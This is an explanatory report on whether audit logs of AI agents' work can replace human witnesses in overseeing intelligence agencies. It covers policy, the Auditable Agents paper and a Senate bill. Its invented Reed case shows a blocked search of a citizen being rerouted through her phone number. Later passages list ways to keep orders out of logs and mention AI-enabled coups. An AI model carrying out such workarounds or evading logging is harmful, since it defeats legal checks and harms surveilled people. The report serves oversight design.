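# Records and audit trails in place of human witnesses in AI-staffed agencies

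## What human witnesses give overseers, and what AI staffing removes

Intelligence services, and parts of the police and the military, work in secret, and democracies have set up courts, committees and inspectors to check on them. These overseers rely on an agency's documents and on questioning the people who worked there and remember what happened. In an AI-staffed agency, where AI systems do much of the work that officials and analysts used to do, fewer people take part in any given operation, so fewer can tell anyone about it afterwards. The usual proposal is to replace their testimony with an audit trail, a time-ordered log from which an outsider can reconstruct what the systems and their users did.

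In a made-up example, the deputy director of an eavesdropping agency wants to know whom a journalist in the agency's own country has been phoning. Ten years ago, nine other people would have known about the order: an aide who wrote it up, a lawyer who looked at it, a collection manager who entered the phone number, an engineer who ran the query, two analysts who mapped the contacts, a translator who handled the foreign calls, an editor who tidied the report and a liaison officer who delivered it. Now the deputy director types the request into a secure terminal, and AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out steps toward a goal, using tools such as databases and email) run the queries, translate the calls, draft the report and file it, so nobody else knows. No public evidence shows a whole operation running this way, but agencies now use AI, or plan to, for drafting, translation and triage.

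### Who may know, and who may ask

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. To see it, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning an official duty that requires that particular information. The most sensitive programmes are kept in compartments, which even people with the highest clearance can enter only if they are admitted by name. So by design, few people know of a secret operation, and most of those who do work for the agency that runs it.

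An overseer is a body that may examine an agency's conduct and is either outside the agency's chain of command or independent within it. In the United States the main ones are the House and Senate intelligence committees, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (which sits in secret and approves certain kinds of surveillance), the inspectors general who work inside agencies but also report to Congress, and review boards such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Britain divides the work between a committee of parliamentarians and a commissioner who has been a senior judge. All of these bodies are far smaller than the agencies they watch. They cannot follow the work as it happens, and they learn most of what they know because someone inside hands it over or tells them.

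### Five things a witness supplies

Much of what an inquiry needs is never written down, such as the phone call before an email, the remark in a corridor that the director wants something done by Friday, or the option that a meeting discussed and dropped. People remember these things, and this *memory of what nobody wrote down* is the most familiar thing a witness brings. A log of AI work may well capture a typed instruction more faithfully than an aide's note did, but it will not capture the conversation between two officials that led to the instruction unless they held it where a machine was recording.

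In a secret agency, a witness's initiative matters more than their memory, because overseers can ask only about what they already suspect. A committee cannot request the files of a programme nobody has told it about, but an employee can report that programme to an inspector general. Officials who refused orders, blew the whistle or leaked have mattered to oversight largely because they raised things no outsider had thought to ask about.

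In an inquiry, a witness can give *answers under questioning*, even to questions that nobody foresaw when the documents were written, such as why they dropped the second target or whether they believed that the lawyer had signed. Intent is hard to establish, and the law often depends on it. The same database query can be a slip or a crime depending on what the person who ran it knew and wanted. Witnesses lie and forget, but a questioner can put pressure on a liar by asking for detail, comparing the story with a colleague's and pointing out the penalty for perjury.

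An overseer can make that comparison with a colleague's story only because several people remember what happened, and no single order can delete their memories. Suppose that each person who knows of an abuse has a one-in-ten chance of telling an overseer the truth about it. With ten such people making independent choices, the chance that at least one tells the truth is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With one person it is 10%, and probably lower if that person is the deputy director, who gave the order. Colleagues' choices aren't fully independent, because they share a boss and a fear of prosecution, so the real gain from having more witnesses is smaller than this calculation suggests, though it would have to be much smaller to disappear.

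Finally, human witnesses supply *knowledge of what a document meant*. Agency files are full of cover names, abbreviations and euphemisms, and of forms that everybody filled in a week late. An outsider can't interpret "handled under the usual arrangement" without someone who knows what the arrangement was. AI may weaken this knowledge even among the staff who stay. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and may spread an illusion of understanding by passing it along. If so, an officer who signed an AI-drafted assessment might be little better able to explain it than the investigator asking about it.

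Human witnesses are poor evidence in some respects. They die, retire, protect their friends and misremember dates, and a fair comparison with logs has to account for these flaws. Still, the five functions are separate, and a log that performs one very well may not perform another at all.

### How far AI staffing has gone

The best public count of government AI uses omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the problem is sharpest. The count comes from an inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget and management arm, collects from federal agencies each year. The 2025 edition, released in April 2026, lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

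The growth figure needs some care. NASA alone went from 18 reported uses to 425, but it told FedScoop that the increase came from fuller reporting and that its actual use had not changed much. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the growth as 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the listed uses with a known status were still in pilot or pre-deployment.

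The availability of chatbots is clearer. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at a FedScoop conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported giving 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot.

For an overseer, the inventory's lack of detail is a bigger problem than the number of uses it lists. Agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact", a label for AI whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information about risk measures that OMB requires. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, note that the typical description is a single sentence. An overseer can learn from such an entry that a system exists, but not who told it to do what,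 or when, because the inventory does not collect that information.

For the secret agencies, the only sources are speeches and press reports. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written with no human involvement. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, and officers managing teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That is the agency's stated position, though it is a little hard to reconcile with an officer running a team of agents.

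The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, both reorganised around AI in 2026. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes how the CIA turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems for cybersecurity and data infrastructure, and opened an office to deal with technology companies. In September, the NSA began to replace its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's director gave the workforce a 30-day clock and that the centers should be fully operational by January 2027. Officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders expect the change to "break things". The reorganisations break up the offices in which people knew how things had been done, but they do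 not show that an AI system has taken over anyone's job.

Agencies are already losing human staff for other reasons. The NSA shed around 2,000 employees in 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is about one in twenty of the roughly 39,000 civilian and military staff listed for the agency in a 2024 Maryland state document. The cause was a government-wide drive to cut staff, and nothing in the reporting suggests that AI replaced those who left. More departures are likely. Half of the government's national security workforce is over 50, only a tenth is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately, according to figures from Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until 2024, reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026). If agencies fill those jobs with software, the number of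 potential witnesses will fall without anyone having decided to reduce it.

It is harder to judge how fast the software is arriving. A Pentagon tool, also open to the intelligence agencies, lets staff chain AI agents together without writing code. Staff have used it to build 100,000 agent tools, an official said at an event covered by AFCEA, an association for defence electronics and communications, but that figure doesn't show how many are in use. In DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026), Major General Robert Kinney, the AI chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, envisions agents working with one another across an entire military command. Yet in GovCIO Media's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value*, he says truly mature uses are in their "very early stages", both at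 his agency and across the federal government. Offices with one official and no colleagues are therefore mostly still to come. This makes now a convenient time to settle the rules for them, while the people who could explain today's procedures are still employed.

### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

The main American policy on the subject is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Most of it is about adopting AI quickly. Agencies must remove barriers to adoption, buy from several vendors and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Vendors must not be able to switch off or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

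The memorandum's short passage on accountability bars the national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command. AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This requirement comes closest to a logging rule, but an agency could monitor a system in real time and satisfy the definition without keeping any records.

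The memorandum has no provision on logs, records, retention or audits, and it gives no role to Congress, the courts, inspectors general or any review board. It does require an agency head who keeps working with a contractor that has repeatedly breached the policy to report that decision in writing within 30 days to two presidential assistants, both of whom work in the White House.

Logging rules could still appear in either of two other documents the memorandum ordered, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements", and a classified annex. Both were due within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. Existing statutes also continue to apply even if the memorandum doesn't mention them, including those on federal records, on which the National Archives issued guidance for AI in 2026.

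The new memorandum replaced a Biden-era one, NSM-25, which came with a framework of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum risk practices. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text puts nothing comparable in its place. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of pairing quick adoption with testing and assurance, but wants Congress to write the accountability mechanisms into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change. He adds that a framework of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

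Horowitz's condition matters more as staff numbers fall. Holding a commander responsible makes sense when the commander has a staff, because the staff can establish what the commander did. Without a staff, the responsible official is also the only witness and has good reason to say little.

### Logs as a substitute, and the objections

The fullest proposal to log everything comes from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of the government's use of AI and designate the logs as federal records. US law requires agencies to keep federal records and forbids destroying them except under an approved retention schedule, which sets how long each class of records must be kept. Without that designation, an administrator could treat the logs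 as a technical by-product and delete them to save disk space.

Forethought would add a system that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally a court or a congressional committee. The plan would also give the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) more auditing capacity and give whistleblowers better legal routes to Congress. Forethought considers it feasible because Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and legislators can attach provisions to them.

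The underlying argument is that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people. An official's reasons stay unknown unless someone gets the official to explain them. Many AI models write out text, called a reasoning trace, while working toward an answer, and their work creates records automatically. Other AI systems can then read far more of those records than any committee staff could. The argument has some merit. The ten people in the older version of the deputy director's operation would have left behind some emails and a form or two, and by the time an inspector arrived five years later, several would have retired and the rest would have been vague about dates. A good log would record the exact wording of the order and the minute it arrived.

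Even if such a log records every input and output, it may not adequately explain why one led to the other. Brookings notes that an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendation may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

A more political objection is that records serve whoever controls them. In February 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 of the agency's past intelligence products retracted or substantially revised (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and internal reviewers agreed that they fell short of professional standards. Retracting a report does not destroy it, and the agency may have been right about all 19. Still, one order changed the official standing of years of documents,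 but it could not affect what the analysts who wrote them remember about how they reached their conclusions.

AI contracts can make that control more complete. Forethought observes that they often require zero data retention, meaning that the company supplying the model keeps no copy of what users typed or what the model returned. This is an understandable demand from a secret agency, but it may leave overseers with no second set of records to check the agency's log against.

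Human witnesses can also act on their own initiative. The same Forethought article that calls AI more auditable also warns that, as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and that this dependence spreads power around. A leader who can replace the staff with AI systems loyal to one person, they write, no longer needs anybody's cooperation, and a secret weapons project could go ahead without any workers who might expose it. Their paper is about the seizure of a whole state, using AI well beyond what existed when they wrote. An agency can lose witnesses under much more ordinary conditions. The deputy director's office loses nine of them when AI agents replace nine people, even if the agents are loyal to the public and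 not very capable.

Forethought proposes automatic flags, which can partly replace the person who would have volunteered a report. But an agency that decides what counts as suspicious and where alerts go controls what gets reported and to whom. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. They expect some, including government oversight, to hold because no one person can remove them alone. The same reasoning favours logging duties that Congress has written into statute over logging policies that an agency head can rewrite.

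Forethought does not define "comprehensive". A log could hold every database query the agents ran and every draft they produced, and still omit the instruction the deputy director typed to start them.

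## Deciding what a log of AI tasking must contain

A log that replaces human witnesses has to record the instructions given to an AI system as well as the work it did. Each *tasking record* in the log shows who gave an instruction, in what words and under what authority, and what followed.

In an invented case, Reed works at an eavesdropping agency and wants to know whom a citizen named Anna Brandt has been talking to. The agency has a database of intercepted communications, and its rules forbid searching for a citizen until a lawyer has approved it. Reed hasn't asked a lawyer. He types his question to an AI assistant, which hands the job to a second agent that only runs searches. The database software recognises Brandt's name as a citizen's and blocks the search. The assistant reports this to Reed, who types "Use her phone number instead." The software doesn't check phone numbers, so the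 search runs and returns 212 calls and messages. The assistant condenses them into a two-page summary and emails it to Reed.

A full tasking record of those few minutes would look something like this:

| Field | Entry in Reed's case | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing person | Reed, logged in at 14:02 with his own card | Find the human who started it |
| Exact instruction | "Who has Anna Brandt been talking to since June?", then "Use her phone number instead" | Compare what he asked for with what he was entitled to ask for |
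| Legal authority cited | The case number of a leak inquiry | Check that the case exists and covers Brandt |
| Model version and standing instructions | The exact release of the model, and the agency's permanent instructions to it | Separate Reed's orders from the system's settings, and run the same model again |
| Data opened | Identifiers of the 212 calls and messages | Work out whose privacy the search affected |
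| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Two searches, with the search terms and the database's response to each | See what the agents actually did |
| Hand-offs between agents | Assistant to search agent, with the text it passed on | Follow the order from Reed to the database |
| Approvals | None requested | Test the rule about lawyers |
| Refusals and retries | Refused at 14:03, ran at 14:05 | Spot an attempt to get round a rule |
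| Output and recipient | Two-page summary, emailed to Reed | Find out who could have used the result |

The log has to record the official's instruction word for word. If it keeps only the assistant's paraphrase, such as "user requested contact analysis", it omits Brandt's name and the remark about the phone number.

Standing instructions are the text that an agency gives a model before any user types anything, such as which requests to refuse. They should be logged as carefully as orders. An administrator who adds the line "treat requests from the director's office as already approved" removes the lawyer's check for that office, without anyone there having to give an order that looks unlawful. The record should hold the standing instructions as they stood when the agent was tasked, and any change to them should get its own tasking record. The record should also include whatever the agent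 had saved in its own memory. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the open-source assistant OpenClaw that told the agent to edit its memory file, which influences how it behaves in later sessions.

### From a record to a verdict

*Auditable Agents* is mainly about what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The paper defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

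The paper defines a verdict as a statement of what the action was, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a given rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different kind of evidence, which gives the paper its five dimensions.

Suppose Reed's agency keeps only a thin log. Its single line records that at 14:05 the account "search-service" called the tool "comms-search" and that the call succeeded.

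*Action recoverability* concerns whether a log shows what happened. Reed's case has four actions that bear on the rules: the hand-off to the search agent, the refused search, the search that ran and the email. The thin log contains one of the four, so its coverage is 25%. Even that entry lacks search terms and results. Nian and colleagues measure missing details separately, as the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action, because a log can list every action an agent took and still be useless for reconstructing any of them.

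The second dimension, *lifecycle coverage*, is how much of the context the log records, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs. Without the refusal at 14:03, the search at 14:05 looks like routine work. The paper counts both the share of phases the log covers and the amount of activity in the gaps, since a log that covers 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand. If the log contains no approval, an auditor may be unable to tell whether nobody approved the search or the software failed to record the approval. The paper leaves this problem open, but suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For an agency, the simplest version would be to ban blank approval fields, so that the software has to write "none requested".

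*Policy checkability* is whether an auditor can tell from the record if a rule was followed. The result for each rule is "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Under the thin log, the lawyer rule is undecidable because the line contains neither Brandt's identity nor anything about approval.

For *responsibility attribution*, the auditor needs the whole chain from the database tool back through the search agent and the assistant to Reed. The paper measures how much of the chain survives, starting from the component that carried out the action and working back towards the person. A partly recovered chain therefore always includes some software but may well lack the human, which is awkward for overseers.

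Finally, *evidence integrity* is how well a log is protected against later changes. The paper grades it on four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs whose entries are linked by hashes (short fingerprints computed from data, which change if the data change), and signed logs, which an outsider can verify without relying on the agency's own system.

| Part of the verdict | Thin log | Full tasking record |
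|---|---|---|
| Action | Some search ran at 14:05 | A search for Brandt's phone number returned 212 items |
| Context | Unknown | A retry, two minutes after a refusal, on Reed's instruction |
| Lawyer must approve first | Undecidable | Violated |
| Responsible | An account called "search-service" | Reed, acting through two agents |
| Protection of the record | None | Signed entries |

A small omission can change who appears to be at fault. If the full record lacked only the words "Use her phone number instead", it would still prove that the search broke the rule. But the search agent would seem to be at fault for apparently thinking of the phone number by itself, while Reed would seem only to have asked a careless question and received more than he should have.

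Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it passes a threshold on each dimension, and they leave whoever deploys it to set the thresholds without guidance. That may be reasonable for a software company, but a secret agency could set its thresholds low enough to declare itself auditable with a fairly poor log, so someone outside the agency would have to set them.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

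The paper's one formal result concerns the design of the log. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields it depends on, and S the steps in the agent's work whose records could help decide π, including any approval steps. The result is that π is undecidable if some field in F is absent from the records of every step in S.

The proof takes two lines. The auditor can decide π only if the union of the fields recorded across S contains F. If a field in F appears in none of those records, the union does not contain F, and the auditor cannot decide π. The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from the paper's definition of "decidable".

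Recording more entries can't make up for a bad log format. To check compliance with the rule about lawyers, an auditor needs to know whom the search concerned, whether that person was a citizen, who approved it, when they approved it and when the search ran. If the log omits the time of approval, a lawyer could sign off the week's searches every Friday afternoon, after they had all run, and no auditor could prove it from the log. The same information would be missing for every approved search, whether the log held a thousand entries or a billion.

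A real investigator would be a little less strict than the proposition. Nobody approved Reed's search, so an entry stating "none requested" proves the violation without any time of approval. Still, whoever designs the log's format also decides which rules can be enforced later. That decision will probably happen in a technical meeting, years before the misconduct. It would be safer for lawmakers to start from the rules they care about, work out which facts are needed to tell whether each rule was broken, and make those facts compulsory fields.

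The framework covers only what the paper calls structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Many of the rules that matter most in intelligence work aren't structural. For example, if the law allows a search only for a genuine foreign intelligence purpose, the log can record the purpose Reed stated, and a program can check that he stated one, but not whether it was his real purpose.

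### Whether such logs are practical

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools that they developed themselves.

For the first, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that looks for security flaws. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 of them, or 44%, as critical. Nearly two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept the AI model's input without checking it. The researchers reason that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but an insecure system could still keep a good log. The raw count may also be too high. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and then automatically classed 615 of them as likely false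 positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plug-ins. These results also provide little evidence about classified systems, which nobody outside can scan.

The second set of results is more useful because it addresses the complaint that full logging would slow everything down. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It checks each tool request against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed, hash-linked record. In tests, it blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks and wrongly flagged about six of 500 harmless requests (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. At the median delay, an agent that made 1,000 tool calls in a day would lose about eight seconds to logging, while a model typically takes between 1 and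 30 seconds to respond once.

Aegis records the agent that made the request and some details of the session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it, which is the part an overseer would most want. In Reed's case, it would record the search agent well but might not identify Reed. Recording the entire chain across several agents, without forcing every supplier to use the same format, is one of the paper's open research problems. An agency that buys from several vendors, as the June memorandum requires, will face this problem early. It could work around part of it by attaching Reed's identity to the job at login and refusing any tool call without that identity.

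The third set of experiments tested how much an investigator could recover if the logs were missing. The method has to be set up before the agents start work. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words to create a statistical pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can later work out from the finished text which agent wrote which part. With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent, and it recovered the order in which the agents had contributed with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4.2%.

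This might help an inquiry establish, for example, that the agency's search agent contributed to the summary of Brandt's calls. It won't lead to Reed, whose typing carries no such pattern. The paper itself describes recovery as no substitute for good logging, because it can't check whether anyone followed a rule or restore a field that the log never captured. Signing an old log has a similar limit, since the signature can't show whether someone changed the log before it was signed.

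The tests so far have all used open-source software, and none was a complete audit of a single system with real violations in it. I think the timing results are good enough to rule out speed as an excuse.

### What section 703 would require

A bill before the US Senate addresses some of the same issues. Section 703 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deals with AI agents that can act directly on data or other systems. It would cover Reed's two agents but not a chatbot that only advises humans, even if an analyst followed its advice every time.

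The bill gives the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, one year from enactment to review whether the agencies' identity and access systems are good enough for AI agents. The review must evaluate how well agents can identify themselves as non-human and whether any action can be traced to a cleared individual on whose behalf the agent is acting. Until the review is complete, the director may not let outside departments use the intelligence agencies' information in those departments' agents, but the intelligence agencies can keep using their own agents.

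After the review, the director must issue guidance on the use of agents, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The director must "consider" a list of controls, to the extent that existing policies don't already contain them, including policies and procedures to log agents' actions and the "associated inputs". A director who considered logging and decided against it would have complied. Traceability has a somewhat firmer place because the review must examine it, but this doesn't make traceability a requirement.

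If the director adopted the logging item, it would supply several fields of the tasking record. "Associated inputs" would naturally include the instruction, although the bill doesn't specify this. The bill doesn't mention legal authority, and the risks it lists are mostly security risks: unauthorised actions, and actions that endanger the user's intent or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A log designed around these risks may lack the fields needed to detect misuse by a user like Reed, whose agents did exactly what he intended.

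The same bill sets stricter requirements for labels on intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Section 706 gives the director 60 days from enactment to set a policy requiring labels that state that AI was used, which system or model was used, for what task, and whom to contact with questions. So the drafters were willing to make fields compulsory when they thought the stakes were high enough. But the contact can be the agency's chief AI officer, and the label need not name the person who gave the instruction. Logging seems to have been a lower priority, since the summary of section 703 in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers labelling, access management and guidance on agents, but not logging.

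None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) lists no vote by the full Senate, and its last entry is the filing of the written report on August 5. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on July 20. That version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general law enforcement powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The article's summary of the main provisions does not mention logging by agents.

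Section 703 could still pass inside a larger bill. Congress enacted the 2025 intelligence act as a division of that year's defence act, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that this year's defence package could appear within days. The package's final text could keep the word "consider", change it to "require" or omit it.

### How a complete-looking log can fail

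Stronger wording would not be enough by itself, because an agency can fill in every field and still end up with a misleading log.

The easiest way to keep the real order out of the log is to give it outside the system. If the deputy director stops Reed in a corridor and asks about Brandt, the tasking record will accurately name Reed as the person who started the search but omit the deputy director. The order could also go in a message that deletes itself, which officials have already used for government business. Such orders leave indirect signs. The instruction may refer to something that isn't in the log ("as discussed", "the names from this morning"), or an official may search for people who have nothing to do with their job. A compulsory field for "on whose behalf" would help a little. Reed could lie in it, but a written lie gives an investigator something specific to question him about.

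An agent may also use a tool that the log doesn't cover. Aegis, for example, can only record requests that pass through it. Nian and colleagues found an OpenClaw add-on that downloaded code from the internet and ran it immediately, outside any protected record, and the FBI has had a search tool that its logging missed. An agency can find such gaps by comparing the database's count of searches with the log's. If the database served 5,000 searches on Tuesday and the agents' log contains 4,600, then 400 came from somewhere else. A summary containing facts that no logged search returned is another sign. Better still, the database can refuse every connection that doesn't come through the logging software.

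Shared accounts make the most important field unreliable. If everyone on a night shift uses the login "watch-desk-3", the record identifies a desk rather than a person. Sharing shows up in patterns of use, such as an account that is active 24 hours a day or in two buildings at once. Agents make the problem worse because engineers often give an agent its own account, and the log then names the agent but not the person it acted for.

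Some systems let an administrator turn logging off, usually for a legitimate reason such as maintenance or an overloaded disk. The resulting gap in the log is ambiguous, since it may just mean that nobody was working. If the system numbers its entries and writes one every minute, even when nothing happens, a gap shows that something is missing, though not what. A stricter design makes the agents' tools stop working whenever the log stops. Agencies will reasonably object that a disk failure could then halt an urgent operation. An emergency override seems an acceptable concession if a second official must authorise it and it notifies an overseer. Protecting existing entries from later alteration is a separate engineering problem.

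Vague instructions are the hardest failure to deal with, because nothing is missing from the record. Suppose Reed had typed only "Sort out the Brandt problem", and the agents had decided on their own to search her calls, list her contacts and draft a request to suspend her clearance. The log would show a short instruction followed by many specific, intrusive steps that no human had asked for. A human subordinate given that order could later tell an inquiry how he had understood it and why. One remedy is to make the agent write out its plan and have Reed confirm it before the agent opens any citizen's data. He would then be on record as having approved the search in plain words. Officials will get used to clicking "confirm", so the agency should probably keep this step for the searches that matter most.

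### How much text this produces

A rough calculation suggests that storage is not a serious obstacle. Assume, purely for illustration, that an agency runs 10,000 agents around the clock and that each one generates 2 megabytes of loggable text an hour, which is roughly 330,000 words. Then

10,000 agents × 2 MB × 8,760 hours ≈ 175 million MB, or about 175 terabytes a year.

One year's log would fit on nine 20-terabyte hard drives, not counting backups. Reading it all within a year would take nearly a million people, each reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 working hours, so overseers will have to search it, sample it or use software to read it.

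Careless design could make the log far larger. At each step of a task, the software commonly sends the model the whole conversation so far. If a task has 100 steps of equal length and the log saves everything sent at every step, it stores 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of text instead of 100, or about 50 times as much as needed. At that rate, the 175 terabytes would become nearly 9,000. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash avoids this duplication.

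Logging search results in full raises a privacy problem. If the log keeps the full text of all 212 of Brandt's calls and messages, it becomes a second copy of material that Reed should never have seen, and a new set of people can read it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that require organisations to hold as little personal data as possible, but they don't offer a worked-out solution. A sensible compromise is to log the identifiers of the 212 items and a hash of what the database returned. An investigator with the right permission could then fetch the originals and confirm that they are what Reed's agents saw, provided the agency hasn't deleted them.

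## Setting how long AI records must be kept

U.S. federal agencies need permission to destroy a federal record, but they can delete anything else once they no longer need it. If an inspector looks for Reed's log two years later, its survival will depend on whether it counted as a federal record and, if it did, on how soon the agency was allowed to destroy it.

### How information becomes a federal record

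The Federal Records Act, a group of statutes in title 44 of the US Code, governs both points. Section 3101, reproduced in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*, requires each agency head to make and preserve records that adequately document the agency's decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The records must also help to protect the legal and financial rights of people directly affected by the agency's activities, such as Anna Brandt. A different statute, the Presidential Records Act, covers the president's staff. The Justice Department declared that act unconstitutional in April, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026).

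The National Archives' *Disposal of Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 33)* defines a record in section 3301. An agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in the course of public business. The information must also be preserved, or "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because its data are informative. In 2014 Congress substituted the phrase "recorded information" for an old list that began with books, papers and maps, as GovInfo's *Public Printing and Documents* shows, so a computer log can qualify as easily as a letter. Preservation is the harder requirement, because what an official writes on a government computer about government business isn't a record if nobody has a reason to keep it.

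To destroy a class of records, an agency proposes a retention schedule to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. The Archivist publishes a notice, takes public comments and approves the schedule if the records will no longer be worth keeping when the retention period ends. For records common to many agencies, the Archives issues General Records Schedules that apply across the government. Section 3314 prohibits destroying federal records any other way.

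Under the statute, if an agency's own schedule and a general schedule cover the same records, the agency must apply the shorter retention period unless the Archivist allows a longer one. A general schedule could therefore require an agency to delete its AI logs within months, even if the agency had planned to keep them for decades.

### The Archives' guidance of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives told agencies how to apply the Federal Records Act to AI. William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, wrote in the covering memo that the advice deals only with that law and sets no policy on privacy, security or the governance of AI. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is written with five uses in mind: asking research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text.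 In all five, a person works with something like a chatbot. None involves an agent that searches a database and passes the results to another agent, although the Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

The Archives holds that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends more on what the agency does with it afterwards, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it, or building it into its own systems. A prompt saved in an agency system is probably a record if someone sent it to colleagues or used it officially for more than personal convenience.

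The passage on audit trails matters most for oversight. Some AI products let employees turn on a log of their own questions, and a log kept only as a memory aid is probably a personal file. An agency may also log everything its employees do, including in an AI system. But "mere retention of the audit trail within the AI system" doesn't establish that the trail is a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. The Archives describes a security department that suspects an employee of misusing resources, copies that person's AI history for a certain period and works from the copy. The copy is a record and belongs in the case file under the agency's filing rules.

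An agency has not necessarily "received" AI-generated text that a vendor passively stores on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. The agency has received it if someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor has no copy, and the law may not yet protect the agency's own log.

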